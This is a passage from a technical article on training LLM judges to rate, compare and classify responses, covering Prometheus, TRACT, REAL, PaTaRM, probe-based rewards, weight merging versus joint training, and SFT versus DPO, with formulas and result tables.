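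A knockout tournament picks a winner from eight responses with only seven comparisons, or 14 judgements if each pair is judged in both orders. But it does not rank the other responses, and one mistake can eliminate the best one. If the judge has an independent 80% chance of picking the best response in each of the three rounds, that response wins the tournament only 51% of the time.

Judging takes longer when the judge also writes explanations. On eight A100 GPUs, JudgeLM-7B took 3 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs without explanations and 50 minutes with them. At those 2023 speeds, comparing all pairs among eight candidates for 1,000 prompts, in both orders, would take about 34 minutes without explanations and more than nine hours with them.

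## How is a judge trained to grade one response, from 1 to 5 or yes or no?

Grading responses one at a time takes less compute than comparing them in pairs, but the judge has no second response to compare against. It has to learn what merits a 4 or a yes from training labels that grade individual responses, and preference data doesn't contain such labels.

### The Feedback Collection

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the Feedback Collection, the training set for the 2023 rating judge Prometheus. Kim and colleagues wrote the first 50 rubrics themselves. They expanded these to 1,000 by repeatedly showing GPT-4 four of them, asking it for a new one and having it paraphrase the result. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 user requests to test its criterion, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5. It then wrote five more responses to each request, one for each score, with feedback explaining the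 score. This produced 100,000 examples, 20,000 at each score.

In this procedure, GPT-4 was first given a score, such as 2, and then asked to write a response that would earn it, with as many sentences as the reference answer and none of the rubric's keywords. The length rule was meant to keep the judge from learning that longer responses score higher.

A response written to deserve a 2 may deserve a 3, though. When GPT-4 graded responses written this way, its grades correlated with the assigned scores at only 0.74. Random variation in GPT-4's grading probably explains little of the disagreement, since its repeated grades of the same responses correlated at 0.84 to 0.95 on three other benchmarks. Prometheus predicted the assigned scores better, at 0.86, but it had trained on 100,000 responses of this kind. On responses from ordinary chatbots, Prometheus's grades correlated with GPT-4's at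 about 0.47.

Kim and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter version with parts of the data missing. The version trained on all the data had a correlation of 0.85 on rubrics it had not seen. This fell to 0.75 without the rubric, 0.67 without the written feedback and 0.63 without the reference answer. With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but somebody has to supply one for every prompt, which is hard for a stream of new user requests.

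The variety of rubrics also mattered. A 13-billion-parameter judge trained on FLASK's 12 general rubrics reached 0.45 on the unseen rubrics, no better than the model it started from. On FLASK's own test questions, it reached 0.52, compared with 0.47 for Prometheus, so a developer who needs only a dozen criteria may do better to train on those.

### Why plain SFT ignores the order of the scores

Prometheus learned with plain SFT, whose cross-entropy loss treats the five scores as five unrelated words. Suppose the correct score is 4 and two judges assign these probabilities:

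| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge P | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Judge Q | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.2 | 3.24 |

Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the correct score, so it is $-\log 0.4$ for both. Judge P is nearly right even when it is wrong, while Judge Q's most likely answer is a 1. The expected score shows the difference. It is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities after input $x$ and critique $c$:

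$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,\pi_\theta(k \mid x, c)$$

Regression-aware training adds the squared error $(\hat y - y^\star)^2$ to the loss, where $y^\star$ is the correct score. Its effect is easiest to see in the logits, the raw numbers $z_k$ that the model converts into the probabilities $\pi_k$. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}(\hat y - y^\star)^2 = 2\,(\hat y - y^\star)\,\pi_k\,(k - \hat y)$$

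and training moves each logit in the opposite direction. Take a judge that gives 0.5 to a score of 1, 0.3 to a 3 and 0.2 to the correct 4, for an expected score of 2.2. Cross-entropy lowers the logits for both 1 and 3, because both are wrong. The squared error lowers the logit for 1 but raises the logit for 3, since a 3 would bring the average closer to 4.

Squared error can also miss a wrong distribution. If the correct score is 4, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has an expected score of 4 and no squared error, yet it would never answer 4. Keeping the cross-entropy term prevents this, because it penalizes the judge for giving the correct score no probability.

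### TRACT: learning to score after one's own critiques

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, applied this idea to judges that write a critique first. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACT}} = \lambda\,(\hat y - y^\star)^2 - \log \pi_\theta(c, y^\star \mid x)$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. They trained on the Feedback Collection, where GPT-4 had written each critique with the score already in mind. In use, a judge has only its own critique to go on, and Chiang and colleagues measured how much this matters on the training examples themselves. After one of GPT-4's critiques, the judge's scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.12 points. After its own critique of the same response, the error was 0.63.

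TRACT therefore trains in two rounds. The judge from the first round writes a new critique and score for every training example. The developers replace that score with the original label and train a fresh copy of the base model on the result. The final judge's error was 0.45 whether its score followed a critique from its training data or a new one it wrote itself.

The base model for the results below was Mistral-7B, and the correlations are averages over four rating benchmarks.

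| Critiques in training | Loss on the score | Score used in testing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | Both terms | Expected | 0.556 |
| None | Squared error | Expected | 0.623 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Written | 0.521 |
| The judge's own | Cross-entropy | Expected | 0.617 |
| The judge's own | Both terms | Expected | 0.650 |

Training with squared error adds only 0.033 here. Using the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, instead of the score it writes helps much more, raising the same judge from 0.521 to 0.617. This is likely because a critique the judge wrote itself sometimes supports a different score from the label. The judge then learns to spread its probability over several scores, which makes any single written score less reliable but works well with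 averaging.

The critique itself adds little. A judge that writes no critique reaches 0.623 and has to produce only one token per response, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who wants only scores.

Two variations failed. When Chiang and colleagues started the second round from the first-round judge instead of the base model, the correlation dropped to 0.515. When they ran ordinary SFT and then trained on the squared error alone, the judge wrote very long critiques and often did not reach a score.

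### REAL: rewarding critiques that lead to accurate scores

TRACT's second round imitates every critique from the first round, good or bad. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to favor the better ones. The judge writes several critiques of the same response, and each one earns the reward

$$r = -(\hat y - y^\star)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, c)$$

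Here $\lambda$ weights the log-probability of the correct score, whereas in TRACT it weights the squared error. An ordinary reward comes from outside the model, but this one depends on the judge's own probabilities, so its gradient has an extra part:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta r \,\big]$$

The left term makes high-reward critiques more likely, and the right term adjusts the probabilities of the scores that follow a given critique, much as TRACT does.

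Suppose the correct score is 5, and the judge would write a 5 after either of two critiques. A reward for correct answers would be the same for both. But if the expected score is 4.99 after one critique and 4.70 after the other, the squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.09, so training on squared error still favors the critique that makes the judge more certain of the 5.

Squared error also suits the way rating judges are usually evaluated, which is by correlation. Correlation is computed over a whole set of scores, so it cannot be the reward for a single score. But Zhang and colleagues prove that the prediction that minimizes expected squared error, which is the average label given what the judge has seen, also maximizes Pearson correlation.

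They trained on the Feedback Collection and tested on the same four benchmarks as TRACT:

| Base model | SFT with squared error, GPT-4's critiques | TRACT | Reinforcement learning, reward for exact score | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.626 | Not run | Not run | 0.710 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for written scores close to the target gave a correlation of 0.634 with Mistral-7B, so a finer reward was not enough without the judge's probabilities. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing among critiques, because removing the right-hand term of the gradient still gave 0.673. However, this requires a good number of critiques per example. With four instead of 16, the correlation was 0.637, hardly above TRACT's.

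The improvement was only on benchmarks unlike the training data. On the Feedback Collection's own test set, REAL scored slightly below TRACT with both smaller models.

On FLASK, training lowered the rank correlation between Qwen3-32B's scores and the reference scores. It was 0.604 before training, fell to 0.529 after SFT with the squared error, and recovered only to 0.586 with REAL. GPT-4's examples from 2023 may do little to improve a strong newer model's judgment of which responses are better, at least on FLASK's general criteria.

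### Taking the expected score from any judge

Computing an expected score requires no special training, only the judge's token probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs the judge on their own hardware. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the expected score with the most likely score for GPT-4o and three small open models, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated each response from 1 to 9 without writing a critique, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

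Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of the pairs, and the benchmark counts a tie as half right. On those pairs, the response with the higher expected score was the better one 69% of the time. Raising accuracy from 50% to 69% on these pairs accounts for 6.7 points of the 7.1-point gain.

Writing a critique first reduced the benefit of averaging. The critique usually settles the score, so the judge's probabilities concentrate on that score and the average adds little information. With expected scores, the judges did better without a critique in 30 of 40 comparisons. TRACT may have been able to combine critiques with expected scores because its judges, unlike these, were trained on their own critiques.

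Trained judges also produce ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, Selene's 70-billion-parameter judge gave both responses in a pair the same score 44% of the time, and Prometheus 2 did so 60% of the time. The ratings were also unstable. Across ten sampled ratings of the same response, even the steadiest models gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and Prometheus 2 about half the time or less. An expected score does not vary between runs if the developer computes it directly from the probabilities, without sampling a critique first.

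This remedy did not work for Prometheus 2. The model did not follow the instruction to output only a number, apparently because its training had fixed it to one output format.

### Getting ratings from preference pairs

Preference labels are far more plentiful than ratings, and *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a rating judge on them. The judge scores the two responses in each pair separately, giving each several scores out of 10. Training rewards the scores that rank the preferred response higher.

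For a score $s_i$ of the preferred response, the margin $\delta_i$ is $s_i$ minus the average score of the rejected response. For a score of the rejected response, it is the preferred response's average minus $s_i$. The reward is then

$$R(\delta_i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \delta_i \le 0 \\ 1.2 & \text{if } 0 < \delta_i \le 2 \\ 1.4 & \text{if } \delta_i > 2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the judge gives the preferred response scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, which average 6.5, and the rejected response scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4, which average 5.5. The 8 is 2.5 points above the rejected response's average and gets a reward of 1.4. The 7 and the 6 get 1.2 each, and the 5 gets nothing. Among the rejected response's scores, the 4 gets 1.4 and the 7 gets nothing. GRPO then makes the reasoning behind the scores with higher rewards more likely. When Jian and colleagues instead gave a flat reward of 1.3 for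 any positive margin, the 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They think it had learned to produce only tiny margins, which a little noise could reverse.

As with Bradley-Terry, only the differences between scores count, so a 7 has to get its meaning from a written scoring guide and an earlier round of SFT on 35,600 judgements by Qwen2.5-72B. Jian and colleagues found that the scores did not simply drift upward during training. But their tests measure which response gets the higher score, or how well the scores guide another model, so they would not reveal a judge whose scores were all one point too high.

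The judge also adds one to three criteria for each response, and these can differ between the two responses in a pair. In one example, about cleaning a showerhead, it graded the rejected answer on comprehensiveness, a criterion it had not listed for the preferred one. The two scores, 8.3 and 4.8, are therefore not based on quite the same standard.

Jian and colleagues trained scalar reward models on the same pairs for comparison. The judges did worse on RewardBench but much better on RM-Bench:

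| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1% | 71.0% |
| Scalar model, 8B | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Scalar model, 14B | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2% | 80.3% |

The comparison is not perfectly even. PaTaRM also learned from the text of the larger model's judgements, which a scalar model cannot use.

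PaTaRM's advantage over the scalar model depended on which model wrote the responses. Jian and colleagues had each 8-billion-parameter model pick the best of eight answers to chat prompts, then measured how often the chosen answer beat one from GPT-4.1-nano. When the small Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of the time, the scalar model's won 14.7%, and random picks won 14.2%. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both models' picks won 59.9% of the time, and random picks won 57.9%.

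### Where yes begins

Many yes-or-no criteria are a matter of degree, so the labeler has to decide how much is enough. In an example from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the question is which process releases energy in stars, and the response names the fusion of hydrogen into helium. One criterion requires the response to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, marked the criterion as not met. A small untrained judge marked it as met, apparently because the response was on the right topic.

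GPT-4o's labels are uncertain. A member of the research team labeled 600 criteria without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with it on 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most of the disagreements were about soft qualities such as clarity and completeness.

The developer also has to choose a cutoff. A judge that writes its more likely answer in effect says yes whenever the probability $p$ of yes is above 0.5, which makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally costly. If a wrong yes costs $C_{\text{yes}}$ and a wrong no costs $C_{\text{no}}$, the cheapest rule is to say yes when

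$$p > \frac{C_{\text{yes}}}{C_{\text{yes}} + C_{\text{no}}}$$

If passing a bad answer is four times as harmful as failing a good one, the cutoff should be 0.8. This assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate and not too extreme. Girrbach and colleagues found that probabilities of yes mostly sit close to 0 or 1. When they do, moving the cutoff changes few verdicts.

Class balance, the proportion of yes and no labels in the training data, also shifts the judge's probabilities. Suppose half of the training examples deserved a yes but 90% of cases in use do. Before the response is read, the odds of a yes are 1 to 1 in training and 9 to 1 in use, so the judge's odds should be multiplied by nine. A probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, then becomes odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, which changes a no to a fairly confident yes. This correction holds only if good and bad responses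 each look the same as they did in training.

Developers can also compensate for imbalanced labels by giving the rarer label more weight in the loss or by creating more examples of it. Zangooei and colleagues do the latter, using responses written to get the opposite label.

### A judge that writes nothing

Xie and colleagues wanted a judge that could supply rewards for reinforcement learning with little compute. Each reward requires a verdict on every criterion in a rubric, and their science rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. They compared a small model's written yes or no with the output of a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state.

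To use the probe, they give the model the question, the response and one criterion, then take the vector $h$ that one of its layers computes at the last token. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The developers choose the layer and the cutoff using a separate set of examples.

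They tested both judges on 4,518 science criteria, using Qwen3-1.7B. Working back from the published error rates and F1 scores, about 62% of the criteria had a yes label, which gives roughly these counts per 100 criteria:

| GPT-4o's label | Written verdict: yes | Written verdict: no, or unreadable | Probe: yes | Probe: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (62) | 56 | 6 | 53 | 9 |
| No (38) | 34 | 4 | 7 | 31 |

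The written verdicts are right about 59% of the time, while answering yes to everything would be right 62% of the time. The written verdicts catch at most four of the 38 unmet criteria, and the probe catches 31. Macro-F1 is 0.443 for the written verdicts and 0.835 for the probe.

The written verdicts came from a model with no training as a judge. SFT on GPT-4o's labels raised their macro-F1 to 0.708. On a second dataset, where every rubric had six criteria in a fixed format, SFT raised the weighted accuracy of written verdicts from 51.8% to 90.2%, above the probe's 87.5%. During SFT, the model learned to judge a whole rubric at once, but in the test it judged one criterion at a time. This mismatch may have limited the gains from SFT on the more varied science rubrics.

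For the reinforcement learning experiment, Xie and colleagues fitted a new probe on 500 responses with 3,766 criterion labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. The reward was the average of the probe's probabilities, weighted by each criterion's importance. They used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base to answer science questions, and repeated the training with written verdicts from an untrained Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o then graded the trained models' answers to 100 new questions:

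| Source of the reward | Final score | 95% interval | Judging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 | |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 | 2.3 hours |
| Written verdicts, Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 | 25.0 hours |

Judging time clearly fell, but the whole training run shortened only from 11.2 to 8.9 hours because much of the judging happens in parallel. The difference in quality is less certain. The intervals overlap a good deal, and the probe, unlike the 8-billion-parameter judge, was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which was also the final evaluator. In blind comparisons, people preferred the probe-trained model to the starting model by 72 to 6, with the rest undecided, but they did not compare it with the model trained on written verdicts.

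A more accurate probe did not give better rewards. The probe on Qwen3-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.864 on the science criteria, but the model trained with it scored only 0.506. By the end of training, the probe gave almost every answer a reward close to 1, and in the groups Xie and colleagues checked, GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

The small probe also performed worse on data unlike its training data. Macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the test included responses from two unfamiliar models. In a separate test on medical rubrics, a probe fitted to science labels scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one fitted to medical labels. Refitting the probe for each field is cheap, since a new set of labels costs a few dollars, but the probe cannot explain why a response failed.

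## Can one model learn all three protocols?

A judge trained on one protocol may fail at another. Wang and colleagues used the two binary benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact and InfoBench, to test open judges that had no training in yes-or-no verdicts. Random guessing would average 50%. Themis-8B, trained only to rate, averaged 49.3%. Auto-J-13B and Prometheus-2-7B, trained both to rate and to compare, averaged 43.9% and 43.6%.

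The task is not especially hard. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a slightly newer version of the general model behind Prometheus-2-7B, scored 77.5% with no judge training, so the training probably damaged an ability the model already had. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) concede in *Prometheus 2* that open models trained in one or two formats lose the flexibility to evaluate in others. But the larger Prometheus 2 judge scored 77.8%, compared with 59.5% for its base model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, partly because Mixtral often ignored the required output format. The judges and the general models also had different prompts, which may explain some of both the drop and the gain.

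### A judge trained on all three

SFR-Judge was trained on 22 datasets. Of these, 14 supplied pairwise examples, seven supplied ratings and five supplied binary labels (four datasets were used for two protocols). The table gives average accuracy for pairwise and binary judgements and average correlation for ratings.

| Model | Pairwise | Rating | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 71.3% | 0.56 | 82.4% |
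| SFR-Judge-8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, untrained | 80.8% | 0.67 | 83.6% |
| SFR-Judge-70B | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |

One model can handle all three protocols. However, judge training contributed little to the results in the binary column, since the 8-billion-parameter model was only about three points behind GPT-4o before that training. SFR-Judge mostly kept its existing ability to make binary judgments, which Prometheus-2-7B seems to have lost.

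SFR-Judge's pairwise lead over GPT-4o is less certain than it looks. Six of the seven benchmarks count only the better result from the two response orders. GPT-4o also used RewardBench's default prompt on most of the benchmarks, while SFR-Judge used prompts written for it. The untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.5% with the default prompt and 80.8% with SFR-Judge's prompts, so better prompts might have helped GPT-4o too.

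Rating also depends more on the critique than pairwise comparison or binary classification does. When SFR-Judge-8B gave its verdict without one, it lost less than a point of accuracy on pairwise and binary tasks, but its rating correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest that a second response gives the judge context it lacks when rating a single response.

None of this shows whether learning one protocol helps or hinders another, because Wang and colleagues did not train versions on a single protocol for comparison.

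### Mixing the data or averaging the weights

Developers can combine protocols in two ways. In joint training, they mix examples of each protocol into one dataset and train a single model on it, as Wang and colleagues did. In weight merging, they train two copies of the same base model separately, one on each protocol, and average the results:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{point}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pair}}$$

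A pointwise judge and a pairwise judge can be merged by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.56 in the pointwise judge and 0.46 in the pairwise judge, an equal average sets it to 0.51. The merged model needs no further training and takes no more compute to run than either original. A variant called DARE discards a random share of each judge's changes from the base model and scales up the rest before merging.

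Kim and colleagues compared the two methods for ratings and pairwise judgements. They took their ratings from the Feedback Collection, which has five responses to each request. For the pairwise data, they formed all ten possible pairs from those five responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. GPT-4 wrote a new comparison for each of the 200,000 pairs. The ratings columns below show the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and the pairwise columns show average agreement with people on three others.

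| Training | Mistral-7B, ratings | Mistral-7B, pairwise | Mixtral-8x7B, ratings | Mixtral-8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Ratings only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairwise only | Not reported | 72.6% | Not reported | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made both models worse at rating than training on ratings alone, while merging made them better. On pairwise tasks, merging beat joint training by almost four points with Mixtral but by less than half a point with Mistral. The smaller model's average of 0.624 is probably a little too high, because it includes a FLASK result of 0.659 that is reported elsewhere for the larger model. With the smaller model's own FLASK result of 0.617, the average would be 0.610, which is still the best in its column.

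Averaging two models can help by canceling some of their random errors. To test this, Kim and colleagues merged two Mistral judges trained on the same protocol with different random seeds. Two merged rating judges had a correlation of 0.517, compared with 0.539 for a single rating judge, and two merged pairwise judges also did slightly worse than one. The gain therefore came from combining different protocols. Kim and colleagues do not claim to know why, but their best guess is that rating and comparing are similar enough for one set of weights to do both, yet different enough to interfere during joint training.

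Merging does not always beat joint training in other settings. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) tested merging on a small model that picks an option from a list and writes no text. They trained four specialist versions, each with an extra skill, and measured how much of the specialists' gains other models could match. The merged model, an average of the four, retained 52% of the gains, while two models trained jointly on all the data achieved 116% and 120%, outperforming the specialists. These were different skills within one task format, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines the outputs of several judges, also reports that adding a moderate pairwise loss improved comparisons without harming scores.

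### Pairs made from yes-or-no examples

Zangooei and colleagues got the opposite result from Prometheus 2 when they trained judges that would only ever have to answer yes or no. Ordinary binary examples contain responses to different prompts, so a response that deserves a yes may differ from one that deserves a no in topic, length and style as well as in the criterion. Two responses to the same prompt, only one of which meets the criterion, should show more directly what decides the label. Zangooei and colleagues make such pairs as follows:

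1. DeepSeek-V3.2 takes a labeled response from the training set and writes a new response to the same prompt that should get the opposite label.
2. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses in both orders. It must pick the one that should get a yes each time. If it does not, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed limit, after which the developers drop the item.
3. Each accepted pair becomes two training examples, one in each order, that ask which response meets the criterion.
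4. Qwen3-8B trains on these pairs and the original yes-or-no examples together. It learns from its own explanations where they reached the right verdict, and from DeepSeek-R1's otherwise.

In one pair, the prompt asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response, labeled unsafe, gives conditions for doing it, such as staying within 10 feet of the person. The new response refuses and offers advice on protecting belongings. It is also longer and opens with a stock phrase, so a judge could learn those cues instead of safety, which is supposed to be the only difference between the two responses.

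Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of six criteria. They tested every version on yes-or-no questions alone. The scores are macro-F1, and the merged column uses the best of three merging weights:

| Criterion | Untrained | Binary only | Pairwise only | Merged | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-generated or human | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
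| Free of criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Free of harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Free of hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool inputs come from the context | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Factually correct | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

Joint training did best on every criterion, and its average beat those of three prompted frontier models. Merging did worse than binary training alone on four of the six criteria. Pairwise training alone barely helped, which suggests that learning to pick the better response does not teach a judge how good a response must be to get a yes.

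The 2.5-point advantage over binary training may come from more data and longer training rather than from the pairwise format. The joint dataset was about twice as large, and each version trained for four passes over its data, so the joint version also had about twice as many training steps. The new responses have known labels and could have served as extra yes-or-no examples, but Zangooei and colleagues did not test that. They also trained each version with only one seed, so the repeated test runs do not show how much the scores would vary across training runs.

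Another problem with the correctness result is that its data contain a right and a wrong answer to each TruthfulQA question, and the two can be split between the training and test sets. If the right answer is in the training set, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a wrong answer to pair with it, which may resemble the wrong answer in the test set. This would help only the versions trained on pairs.

### The curvature argument

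Zangooei and colleagues explain the advantage of joint training by the shapes of the two losses. Near its minimum, a loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and its curvature $h$ measures how steeply the sides rise. Joint training minimizes a weighted sum of the pointwise and pairwise losses, where $w$ is the share of pointwise examples. For a single model weight, the minimum of that sum is

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,h_{\text{point}}\,\theta_{\text{point}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{pair}}\,\theta_{\text{pair}}}{w\,h_{\text{point}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{pair}}}$$

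Suppose the pointwise loss is lowest at 0 and the pairwise loss at 1. The data are half pointwise and half pairwise, and the pointwise loss is nine times as curved. Then

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{0.5 \times 9 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 \times 1}{0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.1$$

Joint training moves 10% of the way to the pairwise optimum, while an equal merge moves 50%. With $h_{\text{point}} = 9$, the extra pointwise loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.045$ for joint training and $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 0.5^2 = 1.125$ for merging, or 25 times as much. A merge with $\lambda = 0.9$ would also give 0.1, but it would move every other weight 10% of the way too, regardless of how the losses curve there.

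By the same formula, joint training can also hurt a judge that only answers yes or no. If the pairwise loss is nine times as curved as the pointwise loss, joint training moves the model 90% of the way to the pairwise optimum, which is bad for such a judge unless the two optima are close together. Zangooei and colleagues therefore set two conditions for useful pairwise data. The pairwise loss should be near its minimum at the pointwise optimum, and it should curve sharply in the directions that determine whether a response meets the criterion.

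They prove the formula for losses that are exactly bowl-shaped, ignoring the limits that an adapter places on the weights. They also prove that joint training and merging give the same model when the curvatures are equal and $\lambda = w$. They conjecture that their own pairs meet the two conditions for joint training to beat merging at every merging weight, but they did not measure any curvature. The test scores match the conjecture, but the larger training set could also have produced them.

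The experiment also tried only three values of $\lambda$: 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Average macro-F1 rose with each step, from 81.3 to 83.4 to 86.6, and the theory suggests that the best value was higher still. In a further proof, which covers random errors from limited data, the best merging weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ compares the benefit of averaging out the two judges' errors with the cost of leaving the pointwise optimum. It follows from the same model that a merge beats pointwise training only when $\lambda > 1/(1+2\kappa)$. On the four criteria where merging lost at 0.75, $\kappa$ must then be below 1/6, which puts the best weight above 0.875. This assumes that macro-F1 follows the loss, but it means that the merges in the table were probably not the best available.

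The theory does not readily explain why merging worked best in Prometheus 2. Zangooei and colleagues attribute that result to separate pointwise and pairwise datasets, whose errors would be less correlated and so more likely to cancel. But Kim and colleagues made their pairs from the same requests, responses and scores as their ratings. A more plausible difference between the studies is that Kim and colleagues' paired responses were not written to differ only in the criterion. Kim and colleagues also needed a judge that could do both tasks, while Zangooei and colleagues needed only one. Prometheus 2 is therefore the more relevant comparison for a developer who needs several protocols, although its base models date from 2023.

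### Agreement between protocols

A model that can use several protocols may still contradict itself. In an example from *FairJudge*, DeepSeek-V3 judged two shortened versions of a sentence about manufacturers around the world. It rated one 6 and the other 8, but called them a tie when comparing them directly. The two ratings are also hard to reconcile with each other, because both versions leave out that the manufacturers are all over the world, and DeepSeek-V3 judged this a serious loss in one and a slight loss in the other.

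Kim and colleagues tested for such gaps by having judges rate each response in a pair separately. They counted a pair as correct if the response people preferred got the higher score. On the Auto-J benchmark without ties, Prometheus-2-7B was right on 68.1% of pairs this way and on 75.1% when it compared the responses directly. GPT-4's accuracy was 54.3% by rating and 83.1% by comparison. Equal scores counted as errors, so part of the gap comes from a rating scale too coarse to separate similar responses.

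Like the multitask version of J1, FairJudge uses the same responses for both protocols. Its training has three stages: SFT on judgements under a rubric, DPO against biases such as a preference for length, and GRPO for agreement between protocols. On its developers' benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter judge's ratings and comparisons agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and 52.9% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The benchmark favors FairJudge because it comes from the same pipeline as the training data, and FairJudge's ratings and comparisons still conflict about a third of the time.

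The GRPO stage in *FairJudge* rewards agreement between the judge's ratings and comparisons less directly than the main text suggests. In the published formula, a comparison earns 2 points if it matches the order of two reference scores and 0 otherwise. If the reference scores are 8 and 6, the judge earns 2 points for choosing the first response, even if it would have rated the second higher. A rating earns 2 points minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. The formula does not compare the judge's verdicts under the two protocols, so training on it can make the judge more consistent only by improving its accuracy under each one.

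This avoids a flaw in rewarding agreement alone, which would give full marks to a judge that rated every response 5 and called every pair a tie. But *FairJudge* reports accuracy and F1, not consistency, for the model without the GRPO stage, so the five-point gain could have come from any of the three stages.

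## Does SFT or DPO produce the better judge?

In four experiments from 2024 to 2026, judges whose training included DPO compared responses more accurately than judges trained with SFT alone, by about 3 to 21 percentage points. The Salesforce group that built SFR-Judge nevertheless dropped DPO and returned to SFT for its next judge, FARE, in 2025. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because FARE uses a kind of SFT that none of them tested.

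The table gives the main results. RISE-Judge is the judge from *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, and HelpSteer3 is a set of human preferences covering general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. Every judge in the last column was also trained with some SFT, either as an earlier training stage or as a term in the loss, though that term has almost no weight in Con-J.

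| Judge | Starting model | Test | Untrained | SFT only | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Pairwise accuracy | 71.3% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| | | Rating correlation | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | | Binary accuracy | 82.4% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Con-J | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Text creation | 53.6% | 54.6% | 72.4% |
| | | Mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 85.0% |
| | | Code | 61.7% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
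| RISE-Judge-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 87.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |
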